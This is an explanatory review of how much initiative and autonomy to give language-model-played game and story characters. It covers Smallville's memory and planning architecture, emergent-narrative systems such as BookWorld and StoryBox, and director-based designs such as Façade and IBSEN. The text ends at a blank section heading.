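# How much initiative to give AI-played characters, and how to limit it

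## What an AI-played character is, and what its autonomy consists of

An AI-played character is a figure in a game, an interactive story, a simulated town or a companion app whose words and actions come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software stores what the character knows, decides when to call the model, and turns the reply into something that happens on screen. The model and this software together form a *character agent*. The language model inside it is the *actor model*, which plays whatever character it is given and brings its own habits to each one.

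Computer-controlled characters are much older than language models. Most still ran on hand-written rules when Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Generative Agents*, and a character that runs on such rules can do only what its author thought of in advance. Language models are attractive because they can improvise, but this means designers must now decide how much a character may do on its own initiative and what stops it, both of which a script used to determine.

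### The loop

A character agent runs in a loop. In each round, the program gives the model a text containing the *persona* (the character's traits, relationships, knowledge and goals), some of the character's memories, and a description of the present situation. The model generates speech, an action or both. The program carries out any action, records what happened, and describes the changed world in the text for the next round.

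Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with 25 characters, shows these stages. The persona of one resident, John Lin, is a single paragraph. He keeps a pharmacy, loves his family, knows one neighbour well and knows of two others he has never met. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. At every time step, the model writes an ordinary sentence about what the character is doing, such as "Isabella is making espresso for a customer" for a resident who works at the café. A server reads the sentence, walks the figure to the counter along a path computed by conventional game code, and switches the coffee machine from idle to brewing. It then sends each character a list of what is within its visual range, and the next round starts. Some of the characters' behaviour comes from the actor model rather than the persona. Smallville's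 residents talk rather formally, which John Lin's persona doesn't call for and which is probably due to instruction tuning, the training that makes a chat model follow requests.

A model can easily propose an action that the game can't carry out, such as vaulting over a bar when the game has no animation for vaulting. Designers use the term *action grounding* for translating the model's words into something the game can execute. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiplayer game in which the software compares the model's proposal with a fixed set of behaviours and runs the closest match, or a safe default if nothing is close enough. The software therefore determines what the character finally does, which can differ from what the model proposed.

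### Reactive, proactive, autonomous

This vocabulary comes from work on software agents in the 1990s. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties that people generally had in mind when they called a system an agent. A *reactive* system perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes in it. A *pro-active* system takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. An *autonomous* system operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some control over its own actions and internal state. A system with *social ability* can interact with other agents and with people. They called this a weak notion of agency. On a stronger notion, designers also describe or build the system using concepts that normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and emotion, as anyone who writes a persona already does.

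In a later text, Jennings and Wooldridge concede that autonomy is "a difficult concept to pin down precisely", and a character can meet one part of their two-part definition without meeting the other. A night watchman in a game may walk the walls for a hundred hours without human input while following a route that an author drew. Running unattended is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. A better measure for characters is how much of their behaviour follows from their own goals and choices rather than those of an author, a director, a user or the program.

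*Initiative*, as distinct from autonomy, is action that no user or event has just prompted. The watchman has plenty of it, despite having almost no autonomy. A merchant who speaks only when a player speaks first has no initiative, but she has some autonomy if she refuses to sell to a player she has come to distrust. Discussions of "autonomous characters" often conflate the two, which makes it unclear whether a designer who wants a less autonomous character should remove the timer or the goals.

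"Proactive" is also used loosely. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that people apply the label to simple reminders, which differ fundamentally from systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. They cite a stricter definition from organisational psychology, in which proactive behaviour is self-initiated, looks to the future and tries to change something. For characters, the broad sense is more useful because a player often cannot tell the cases apart. In this sense, proactive behaviour is whatever a character does because of a goal, a plan or a timer, and reactive behaviour is a response to what has just happened. This includes behaviour that is only minimally proactive, such as a villager calling out a greeting every ninety seconds.

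### Believability

An assistant that acts unprompted may save its user work, but the older reason for wanting characters to do so is artistic. It goes back to the Oz project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that worked on interactive drama in the 1990s. The group wanted to create *believable agents*. Mateas (1999), a member, explains in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* that a believable character seems lifelike, acts in ways that make sense, and lets the audience suspend disbelief. "Believable" here does not mean honest or realistic. Bugs Bunny, for example, is believable but not realistic. Joe Bates, also of the Oz project, wrote that such agents "provide the illusion of life, thus permitting the audience's suspension of disbelief" (quoted by Wooldridge and Jennings in *Believable Agents*).

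The Oz group drew up a list of requirements for believable characters from what animators and playwrights had written about their craft. The list includes personality, emotion, change over time, social relationships and self-motivation. A self-motivated character has its own drives and desires and pursues them whether or not anyone is interacting with it. The group therefore treated initiative as a condition for seeming alive. Competence did not matter much, since a character may be a fool. Mateas writes that an agent is a success if the audience finds it believable, and the group did not look for an objective test. Believability in this sense is how far observers take the character to be acting from a mind and will of its own.

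The same group wanted artists to keep fine control over their creations, and it distrusted systems whose behaviour nobody could predict without running them. This wish for control conflicts with the wish to give characters drives of their own, because a character with its own drives, played by a model that improvises, will eventually do something its author did not intend.

Lifelike behaviour in an AI-played character does not show that it has agency. Park and colleagues write in a footnote to *Generative Agents* that phrases about agents doing things or going places are shorthand, and that the behaviours, like those of animated Disney characters, "do not imply genuine agency". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) distinguishes doing things by oneself from having things be *up to* oneself. A Mars rover does things by itself, but whether it explores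 is not up to it. By contrast, it can be up to a cat whether a glass goes off the table. On this account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its surroundings. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this standard, but they named the architecture of *Generative Agents*, combined with further modules, as a possible route to genuine agency. The footnote therefore leaves open whether a character agent could ever have agency.

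A person can program when a character acts and still see a will in what it does. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own *companions*, character agents whose purpose is a continuing relationship with the user. One had set her companion to wake on a schedule. Once, after waking, the companion searched the website of a school she had mentioned in passing and regretted not attending. She told the interviewers that the waking was programmed, but that what the companion then wanted to do was his own decision. The researchers recruited people who already had such relationships, nine of them romantic, so the interviews cannot show how common this impression is.

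### Events, plans and timers

Three things can prompt a character to act. An *event* is something that has just happened in the character's world, such as a player speaking to it or the stove catching fire. A *plan* is a stored list of things to do and when to do them. A *timer*, which designers call a *heartbeat*, runs the model at intervals so that the character can act even when nothing has happened.

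Smallville uses events and plans together. At each step, the program describes to the model what the character has just perceived and has it choose whether the character continues with the plan or reacts. If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", in the next moment she turns it off and starts breakfast again. The plan keeps behaviour coherent when little is happening. When the program gave the model only the time and asked what a student named Klaus should do now, Klaus had lunch at noon, at half past twelve and at one.

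In the game that Guo and colleagues run, a timer, or heartbeat, wakes every character every 40 seconds. A plan also needs a clock, but it gives the model a specific item that is due, while a timer alone gives it only a chance to act. Pulse, an open-source companion whose code Feng and colleagues inspected, lets the model choose between exploring, creating, contacting the user and resting. Across the systems they examined, code triggers each opportunity to act and the model chooses what to do with it.

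Plans and timers also persist after the situation that prompted them has passed. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count stored triggers among the records that can authorise later action, and warn that software rarely rechecks whether such a record should still have that authority. A character who decided on Monday to confront a thief may still set out on Friday, after the thief has returned the money, if the plan is still stored.

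Several triggers can fire at once. Suppose that at noon a cook is due to start the stew, a guest asks for a room, a rival insults her from the doorway, and her heartbeat fires. She has one body and one voice, and each call to the model takes time. If the program handles triggers in the order they arrive, she may stir the pot while the player waits, or abandon the stew for good at the first insult. The program therefore needs an order of priority. Guo and colleagues fix one in code. Player input comes first, responses to other characters and to events come next, and self-started behaviour runs only when neither is waiting. Smallville instead has the model decide whether a character keeps to its plan or reacts.

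Either arrangement settles part of the character's autonomy. A fixed order is predictable, but in a crowded room a character with this ranking may rarely pursue anything of its own. If the judgement is left to the model, a cook may finish the stew before responding to anyone, but she may also never respond.

### Four design questions

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) is about assistants and still builds on the 1995 definition. It holds that an agent acting without a request must judge whether to act, what to do, and when and how to do it. The designer of a character faces four similar questions.

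When the character may act depends on its triggers, their order of priority, and any pauses the program imposes between unprompted acts.

Characters differ from assistants in what they may aim at. Oh and colleagues define proactivity as behaviour that addresses the user's needs, opportunities or problems, but a smuggler in a game has no duty to address these. Wooldridge and Jennings found further attributes in discussions of agents, including benevolence (the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask) and veracity (the assumption that they do not knowingly pass on false information). Good fiction needs characters who have conflicting goals and who lie.

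A character's autonomy depends partly on which actions are open to it. Grounding limits the character to actions the game can execute. *Gating* narrows these further by making an action available only while the program confirms that certain conditions are met. For example, a guard can unlock the cell only if the key is in his pocket.

The power to redirect or stop a character may belong to the user, the author, another component of the software, or nobody. *Steering* is user influence that leaves the character some choice in how to carry it out. In Smallville, for example, a user can speak as a character's "inner voice". When a user told John Lin in this way to stand for election against his neighbour Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

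A designer can write any of these settings into code or only into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Feng and colleagues found that whether a limit holds depends on which one enforces it.

### One innkeeper, four versions

The simplest version of an innkeeper in a fantasy game stands behind the bar, answers when a player talks to her, and fetches stew when asked. In the next version, she follows a daily plan, opening the shutters at six and sweeping at ten whether or not a player is there. In the third, the designer lets her cross the room and start conversations with travellers, who may have news of her missing brother. In the last, she locks up and walks to the mill to settle a grudge against the miller, who has been cheating her on flour for years.

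| Version | When she may act | What she may aim at | Actions open to her | Who can redirect or stop her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when spoken to | When a player addresses her | Serving guests | Talking, cooking, serving, sweeping, walking about the inn | The player, by asking for something or by keeping quiet |
| Follows a daily plan | Also at the hours in her plan | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
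| Approaches the player | Also when a heartbeat fires and a player is in the room | Also getting news of her brother | Unchanged | The player, who now needs a way to refuse |
| Leaves to pursue a grudge | Unchanged | Also getting even with the miller | Also leaving the inn, accusing, damaging property | Also someone besides the player, who may be miles away |

The daily plan changes one setting, though it looks like a larger step because the inn now seems to have a life of its own. The character gains autonomy if the model draws up the day from her persona, but hardly any if the author wrote the timetable.

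Letting a character approach the player complicates the design more than it appears to. When characters only respond, a player who wants to be left alone can simply say nothing. That no longer works once a character can start a conversation, so the designer has to decide whether "not now" keeps it away for five minutes or the rest of the evening, and whether code or the model tracks the time.

The innkeeper's grudge has consequences beyond the room she is in. A player may arrive to find the inn shut and the quest that began there out of reach, for reasons that make sense in the innkeeper's own story. The designer could let her leave only when a stable boy can serve in her place. A *director*, a component that steers characters towards the goals of the plot, could send the miller to her instead. Or the designer could let the inn close, having decided that the game is meant to produce events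 like this.

Designers and researchers answer the four questions in four broad ways. In the first, characters have goals of their own, and the story grows out of how they pursue them. In the second, a director oversees the characters, like the drama manager of the Oz project, which Mateas describes as able to see everything in the world and to induce characters to follow a course of action. In the third, characters act as they like within limits the program enforces. In the fourth, the user keeps the initiative, and a character starts nothing that the user has not asked for or agreed to in advance.

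## The case for characters that pursue their own goals

People who hold this view think a designer should give a character a past, some wants and a world that responds to her, and then let her act on her own. If a miller has cheated an innkeeper for years and she knows where he lives, they would let her go to the mill, because a grudge she never acts on is only background detail.

The Oz group argued that a character with drives of its own seems alive. Motives also connect a character's actions. For example, a player who finds the inn locked can ask around, hear about the innkeeper's trouble getting flour, and guess that the innkeeper will soon need a new supplier.

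Players in an open world constantly do things that no author planned for. Park and colleagues call it untenable to write enough behaviour by hand to cover the possible interactions. Earlier researchers tried to solve this with cognitive architectures, programs that kept short-term and long-term memories and ran in cycles of perceiving, planning and acting. Characters built this way flew planes in combat training simulations and fought in shooting games, but they could choose only among procedures that a person had written. A language model removes that restriction. If a player floods the cellar, a scripted innkeeper may carry on sweeping, while a model-played innkeeper who wants to keep her inn open can start bailing or accuse the miller of causing the flood.

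Characters that pursue their own goals could also produce better stories with less writing. An author of a branching plot has to write every branch, and ten two-way choices that never rejoin lead to 1,024 endings. *Elsewise* (2026) places such plots at one end of a range and *emergent narrative* at the other. In emergent narrative, the storyline comes out of a simulation or an AI model, and the author designs rules instead of writing scenes. Chen, Pan and Li (2025) argue in *StoryBox* that stories that grow from a fixed outline can also feel forced or predictable. Ran, Wang and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing in *BookWorld* that fictional characters, once established, should "take on a life of their own", free of their authors.

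### Emergent narrative before language models

*Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* (2020) traces the term "emergent narrative" to an early paper by the computer scientist Ruth Aylett. In interactive stories, the author wants the story to go somewhere and the player wants to change where it goes. Aylett proposed addressing this old problem by putting the author's intentions into the characters. An author who wants a story about bullying creates a bully and a victim instead of planning the scenes, and most of what the characters do together will be about bullying. Aylett and her colleagues later made *FearNot!*, an educational program in which children take the victim's part and try out ways of coping.

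Thespian, a system from 2005, also derives the story's events from the goals and decisions of individual characters (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026, *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*).

Suspense and comedy often depend on events coming in the right order, but a character who pursues her own goals and knows only her own situation has no reason to keep to that order. This weakness was apparent as early as 2002, when *Anticipatory Guidance of Plot* observed that characters in most storytelling systems of this kind only responded to what they perceived, and that few researchers had worked on combining this with control of the plot.

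### The Generative Agents architecture

Many later characters follow the architecture behind Smallville, which was published in 2023. It ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could process only a limited amount of text at once, so much of the design deals with selecting the information to give the model when a character acts.

Everything a character perceives or does goes into a list called the *memory stream*. Each entry is a sentence, stored with the times it was created and last retrieved. An entry might record an empty refrigerator or a conversation about a party. The list soon becomes too long to give to the model, and summarising it produces bland characters. When the model worked from a summary of all Isabella's experiences, she said she was passionate about collaborations for events and about cleanliness in the café. When it worked from a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people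 feel welcome and about her Valentine's Day party.

To choose those memories, the program scores every entry against the current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance when the memory is new, using a whole number from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up). For relevance, the program converts the memory and the situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the character's memories, and adds them with equal weight. The program puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt until it is full.

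Suppose a classmate asks Maria, a student with only three memories, what to study for a chemistry test. The model actually gave the importance ratings of 2 and 8 below to such events, but the other inputs are invented. Each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up her room | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
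| Studying chemistry at the café | 20 | 0.905 → 0.49 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Asking her crush out on a date | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.24 → 0.20 | 1.20 |

The chemistry memory ranks first, as it should. The date ranks second, although it is the oldest memory and has little to do with chemistry, so if the prompt has room for two memories, Maria discusses the test with her crush on her mind. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so a memory that comes up often stays recent. Characters built this way can have preoccupations, which bring them close to having goals of their own.

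A character can't learn much about what she cares about from observations alone. When a user asked Klaus, another student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he only met in passing, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories. The architecture therefore includes *reflection*. The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events, and once the sum passes 150, it has the model think about them. That takes 76 events rated 2 but only 19 rated 8, so characters reflect more when more is happening to them. In Smallville, they reflected two or three times a day.

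To reflect, the model reads the character's 100 latest memories and writes three questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, citing the memories that support each one. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

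Each morning, the model uses a description of the character and a summary of the day before to outline the new day in five to eight items. For Eddy Lin, a music student and the son of the pharmacist John, one item was to work on a composition from one to five in the afternoon. The model splits this into hours, with brainstorming at one and a break at four, and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, so that Eddy has a snack at 4:00, takes a short walk at 4:05 and tidies up at 4:50. Plans also go into the memory stream, so a character can recall them when deciding what to do.

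The program uses the same memories to check whether a character should keep to its plan or react. For example, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The program looks up what John knows about Eddy, including that he likes to walk while thinking about music, and prompts the model to decide whether John should react and how. John decides to ask about the composition, so the program rewrites his plan from that moment and generates the conversation. His father's approach is an event for Eddy, so the program runs the same check for him, which is how one character's initiative prompts another's.

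### The Valentine's Day party

Before the simulation began, Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention to hold a party there from five to seven on 14 February. They also gave Maria a crush on Klaus, but they scripted nothing else about the party.

Isabella invited friends and customers as she ran into them. She spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating and asked Maria to help, and Maria agreed. That night, Maria invited Klaus to the party, and he accepted. Maria used the party as a chance to spend an evening with Klaus, although neither Isabella nor the researchers had told her to.

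By the end of two game days, twelve characters besides Isabella knew about the party. The researchers found the conversation in which each of them had heard about it, so none had made it up. Five of the twelve came. Three others had something else to do, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but never included the party in their plans for the day.

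The news also spread in later runs. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the town several times with a cheaper version of the architecture. Between 12 and 17 characters knew about the party each time, compared with 13 in the original, counting Isabella. News that Sam was running for mayor reached between 4 and 12 characters, compared with 8 in the original.

The party is good evidence that characters can work out how to pursue a goal and draw others in. It is weaker evidence that they can come up with goals, since the researchers supplied both Isabella's aim and Maria's crush. A party is also an easy project for characters who tend to agree, and a feud or a theft would have been a harder test.

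### Where later characters get their motives

The systems of 2025 and 2026 give more weight to what a character wants. But because they also produce stories for people to read, they bring back some of the central control that the approach was supposed to remove.

BookWorld takes its characters from existing novels. Software extracts their profiles, along with facts about the fictional world, such as that ordinary people in *Harry Potter* should not know that wizards exist. Each character starts by forming a long-term motivation, such as defending their country, and their goals, condition and memories change as the story goes on. Characters describe their actions in ordinary language instead of choosing from a list. They initiate actions on their turn and react when someone else's action is aimed at them. In Free Mode, they do as they like within their established personalities. In Script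 Mode, a user supplies an outline, and a *world agent*, a model that runs everything apart from the characters, instructs the characters act by act.

The world agent has considerable power even in Free Mode. It picks the cast of each scene from characters who are in the same place, and decides who initiates the next action, partly according to what the story needs. It can also generate conflict-filled events when the user's settings call for them. Ran and colleagues want characters to live beyond their authors' control, but even they concede that without guidance, characters may lose sight of clear goals and repeat themselves.

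StoryBox leaves the characters more to themselves while the simulation runs. They live in a simulated world much like Smallville and make new plans every day. Each character also has a setting for "abnormal behaviour", the probability that she will drop her plan to do something else or pick a quarrel. Chen and colleagues reasoned that characters who keep to their routines make dull stories, and their tests supported this. Removing the abnormal behaviour hurt the stories more than removing either of two other components did, and it did the most damage to creativity, character development and the quality of conflict. This result is awkward for the case for characters that pursue their own goals, though, because chance decides whether a character breaks her routine, even if her persona may shape what she does instead.

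When the simulation ends, a Storyteller Agent reads summaries of the events, chooses a genre, a title, themes and conflicts, and retrieves events that suit each chapter. The stories average about 12,000 words. In paired comparisons, 78 readers preferred them to stories from several other methods, including some that work from outlines. Chen and colleagues also varied the simulation from one to 30 days while keeping the story the same length. Character development and conflict improved with more simulated time, while plot hardly changed, probably because the Storyteller Agent supplies most of it. Overall quality rose clearly up to seven days and only slightly after that.

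*EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate step for forming motives. A model called the World Model picks the cast of a scene, then the place and the situation. Each cast member then forms a motivation for that scene. Until the scene ends, the World Model repeatedly chooses who acts, that character thinks, speaks or does something, and the World Model updates the world. The program then revises each character's profile to reflect what happened. Characters can see their own earlier thoughts but not anyone else's, so they can keep their motives secret.

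The separate step seems to help. When both systems ran on GPT-5.3 Chat, a judging model scored the characters' motivations 84 out of 100 in EvolvingWorld and 62 in BookWorld. The actor model mattered even more, as EvolvingWorld's score was only 27 with a small Llama model.

The order of the steps limits what such a motive can do, because a character forms it after the World Model has decided where she is, who is with her and what is going on. The innkeeper may arrive at a scene in her kitchen determined to confront the miller, but she can't go to the mill until the World Model places her there.

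| | Smallville | BookWorld, Free Mode | StoryBox | EvolvingWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of motives | Persona, reflections, daily plans | Long-term motivation, changing goals | Persona, daily plans, random departures from them | A new motivation for each scene |
| Who is present | Whoever walks in | World agent chooses among those in one place | Whoever walks in | World Model chooses |
| Where it happens | Characters decide | Characters decide, between scenes | Characters decide | World Model chooses |
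| Who acts next | Every character acts at each step | World agent chooses | Characters act one at a time | World Model chooses |
| What becomes of the record | Nobody edits it | A model rewrites it as a novel | Storyteller Agent selects and shapes events | It carries over into later scenes |

Defenders can fairly reply that choosing a cast is different from choosing what the cast does. A playwright who locks two enemies in a lift hasn't written their quarrel. But if the world component keeps putting enemies together, it is doing much of an author's work and should get part of the credit for a good story.

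### Characters that give way or run dry

The strongest objection comes from Smallville itself, where some of the goals Isabella was pursuing after two days had come from her customers. Guests kept making suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, even though these didn't suit her interests or character. When somebody later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The memory system probably made this worse, since every polite yes became a memory, and both retrieval and reflection use memories as evidence of who a character is.

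The case for characters that pursue their own goals assumes that their behaviour follows from their own motives. That can hardly be true if those motives change to match whoever spoke last. Changing motives this way also makes for poor fiction. One character, Mei Lin, would end a chat with her own husband by telling him it had been good talking to him.

Park and colleagues suspected instruction tuning here too, and expected characters to improve as language models did. Zong and colleagues offer a method that designers can build, a *hidden tracker* for each character that records weak signs of change without altering the profile. Moods can shift quickly, but a personality trait changes only after evidence builds up over several scenes. With a tracker like this, a single Shakespeare enthusiast would probably not have converted Isabella, though a series of them still might. In the comparison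 with BookWorld, again with GPT-5.3 Chat, the judging model's score for how smoothly profiles evolved rose from 31 to 80.

Characters can also run out of things to do. Yu and colleagues repeatedly ran a three-person version of the town, counting the kinds of activity, and eventually no new ones appeared. The characters kept close to their profiles, and the randomness in the model's output changed the wording more than the behaviour. To remedy this, the researchers added a few randomly chosen memories to the prompt, which they call *mind wandering*, and the range of activities grew. In one case, the prompt included a memory that the toilet was idle, and Isabella decided to clean it before her guests arrived.

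Two students and a café owner in a town that never changes may not have much to do, and Yu and colleagues limit their claim to fixed environments. Still, the remedies all rely partly on something outside the character's goals. StoryBox rolls dice, BookWorld introduces events, and mind wandering draws memories at random. A defender of goal-driven characters can answer that people's lives also depend on chance, and that people show their character in how they respond to it. That seems right, but it means giving up the strongest form of the view, that motives alone keep a story going.

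BookWorld's characters are also indecisive in complicated situations. Ran and colleagues attribute this to role-play research having focused on one-to-one chat, where a character seldom has to make decisions. EvolvingWorld limits characters' motives because they all share one objective world, while characters in novels often act on mistaken or biased beliefs about theirs. Zong and colleagues left out these subjective views because keeping a separate world for every character would make the system much more complex. Leaving them out makes it harder for the innkeeper to hate the miller for years because she wrongly believes the miller cheated her.

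### What the author gives up

The oldest objection is that the author loses control of the story, and Clerc and colleagues have measured this loss. They built an interactive version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter, and ran it under three story managers. An open manager carries out what the player asks, inventing new actions where necessary, and occasionally triggers a random event instead. A repair manager does the same but adds new events if the story gets stuck. Under the autonomous manager, the other characters, including the wolf, each get a turn after the player's. A character can trigger an event that the author wrote, propose a new one, or wait. A language model played the hunter in 100 sessions per manager.

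The score for author intent, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined how many of the author's key stages a session passed through with how much of what happened came from the author's design. Autonomous characters scored 0.04, the open manager 0.47 and the repair manager 0.44. Autonomous characters scored highest on player agency, the share of the player's proposals that the manager carried out unchanged, with 0.68 against 0.44 for the open manager and 0.27 for the repair manager.

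Both results are somewhat less dramatic than they look. Any improvised event lowers the score for author intent, however well it fits the story, although Clerc and colleagues add that the characters also drifted away from the planned stages. The high score for agency comes partly from how the managers work. With autonomous characters, the wolf acts after the hunter, so no event replaces the player's action, as sometimes happens with the open manager. The measure also doesn't account for whether an accepted action made any difference, so the hunter may act freely while the wolf changes the story elsewhere. The results come from one scenario without human players, and the size of the gap could easily differ in another game.

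A defender could reply, in the spirit of Aylett's early proposal, that Clerc and colleagues should have looked for the author's intentions in the characters rather than in the planned stages. On that view, a session can miss every planned stage and still be the story the author wanted, provided that the wolf stays hungry and the girl stays trusting. This works well for an author who cares about a theme or a relationship, as in *FearNot!*, but it does little for one who needs the wolf to have eaten the grandmother by the third scene.

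Others accept less reliable control over characters in exchange for their autonomy. *Digital Storytelling for Competence Development in Games* (2024) sets out conditions for directing autonomous characters. The direction has to come in small steps and take opportunities as they arise, and the story's goals have to be optional. Characters should also stay in character, so they may ignore a suggestion. The paper quotes the researcher Swartjes, who called this kind of control unreliable, but also "the price to pay for trying to control autonomous believable agents".

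Designers can choose how much control over the story to give up. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) compares story managers that range from open to scripted, and finds the most interesting ones in between, where the player keeps enough freedom and the story stays coherent. StoryBox avoids the choice by letting characters act freely and having its Storyteller Agent pick out the story afterwards. That suits a novel, because readers never see the dull events the agent leaves out, but a player in the middle of a game has to sit through them.

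## The case for an author or director who controls the plot

Someone who holds this view would say that the innkeeper's walk to the mill is wasted if she takes it at the wrong time. She might go while the player is asleep and settle with the miller in ten minutes, and the player would miss the best scene in the game. Characters left to themselves wander, but a story needs a shape, in which trouble builds, secrets come out when they hurt most, and the ending follows from what came before. On this view, players remember moments that somebody designed, and a game should make sure those moments happen.

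Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar case about software in *IBSEN*. They argue that better characters will hardly solve the problem, because nothing in a group of separate characters is responsible for the plot. They therefore add a director, a language model that tells the characters what the next few lines require.

The *Little Red Riding Hood* sessions that Clerc and colleagues ran support part of this argument. The researchers scored robustness by combining how often a session reached the story's goal with how often the program could carry out the chosen action. The repair manager, which adds events when the story gets stuck, scored 0.76, and 80% of its sessions reached the goal, compared with 0.58 and 52% for the open manager. A little control therefore helped a good deal. Autonomous characters scored 0.63, so stories broke down no more often with them than under the open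 manager, but the author lost the planned route to the ending.

### Strong story and strong autonomy

Researchers in interactive drama call the two positions *strong autonomy*, which leaves the plot to the characters' own decisions, and *strong story*, in which one component with a view of the whole plot decides what the characters do next. Most systems built so far fall somewhere in between.

*Façade* (2005), a game by Michael Mateas of the Oz group and the designer Andrew Stern, is close to the strong-story end. The player visits Trip and Grace, old friends whose marriage is failing, and can type anything to them. A *drama manager* builds the evening from *beats*, short pieces of dramatic action that the designers wrote in advance. It chooses each beat according to what has happened so far and how tense the story should be by then. Within a beat, the couple react to the player by laughing,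 taking offence or, if the player keeps being rude, throwing the player out. The evening still moves from small talk to a quarrel, and a player who stays to the end sees the couple split up, make peace or carry on as before.

Mateas and Stern took five years to make this one evening in one flat. They planned a sequel with ten characters, had stopped work on it by 2013, and said in 2024 that they had started again. The hand-written approach also failed when the software did not recognise what a player had typed. Grace and Trip often stared awkwardly or looked horrified, which made the game famous on YouTube. A language model removes much of that difficulty because it can answer almost anything a player types, but Grace may then say things that no beat allows for.

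In 2002, another group, working on *directable characters*, assumed that a central manager would run the story and asked what a character needs in order to take its instructions in real time. The character has to do what the manager wants while staying true to its author's design and to the rules of its role, such as military doctrine, and these demands can conflict. Suppose the story needs a sentry to leave the gate so that the player can slip through, but his orders are to stay. Simply walking off would make him unbelievable, while refusing would stall the story. The group proposed characters that pursue goals and improvise coherently. Such a sentry might go to investigate a noise behind the wall, which his orders allow.

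### How IBSEN directs a scene

IBSEN was an early attempt to use a language model as a director. A theatre writer adapted Henrik Ibsen's play *Hedda Gabler* for it. In the new version, Hedda is running for president and holds a press conference about the suicide of her former lover, Eilert, who shot himself with a pistol she had given him. The script has seven acts and 14 objectives, which the director works through in order. One objective is for Brack, an acquaintance, to hint to Hedda that he knows where the pistol came from.

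The director uses the current objective and the characters' descriptions, relationships and relevant memories to outline how the scene could reach the objective. It then turns the outline into a draft of the next five turns, which sets out who speaks and roughly what they say.

The director gives the actor an instruction rather than the drafted line. The instruction contains the outline, a brief synopsis of the line and a few keywords on how to play it. The actor then writes its own line, using the character's persona, the dialogue so far and memories that the software has rewritten in the character's voice. Han and colleagues settled on this method after finding that actors who saw the draft often repeated it word for word, while actors without direction could move the plot away from its objective.

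After the actor speaks, the director reads the dialogue and decides whether the scene has met the objective. If it has, the director moves on to the next objective and drafts a new scene. If not, the director continues with the next turn of the existing draft.

A human player can take the part of a journalist and interrupt at any turn. Unless the interruption completes the objective, the director replaces its outline and draft with new ones that start from what the player did. In one session, when Hedda's assistant called everyone to the press conference, the journalist cried out for them to wait, but the assistant apologised and said that they really had to go. In another, the journalist told a colleague beforehand that Hedda had supplied the pistol, and at the press conference a third journalist asked her about rumours of a pistol. The press conference took place in both sessions, but the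 player made it harder for Hedda in the second.

To evaluate the system, Han and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate ten complete plays without a player. If the director had not judged an objective complete after nine turns, the program marked it complete anyway, which happened with 11 of the 140 objectives. This low count is limited evidence of success, because the director judged when the other objectives were complete. People agreed with 82% of its decisions that an objective was complete, and it detected 72% of the completions that people saw. The plot therefore sometimes moved on before the required event had happened, and sometimes stayed on an objective that was already complete.

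ChatGPT scored the plays from 1 to 4, giving them 3.63 for coherence, 2.96 for logic and only 2.77 for the consistency of the characters. The writer wanted Hedda to be devastated when her husband takes over Eilert's work, but she told him that it was wonderful news. She also tended to confess to things that Ibsen's Hedda would have hidden, such as burning Eilert's notebook. A director can call for despair, but the actor model still has to play it, and here the model's tendency to be positive overrode the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo had the same fault. Han and colleagues concluded that IBSEN might suit scripts with fewer moral conflicts. Current models are far more capable, so these results are better evidence of where direction can fail than of how often it fails now.

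Player interruptions caused a different difficulty. The director usually still reached its objective if the journalist spoke up only occasionally, but it was less likely to do so within nine turns if he spoke often, because each interruption made it discard its plan and the new plans tended to involve the player more. The researchers did not let the player act twice in a row, a restriction that many players of a real game would resent.

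### How much a director should decide

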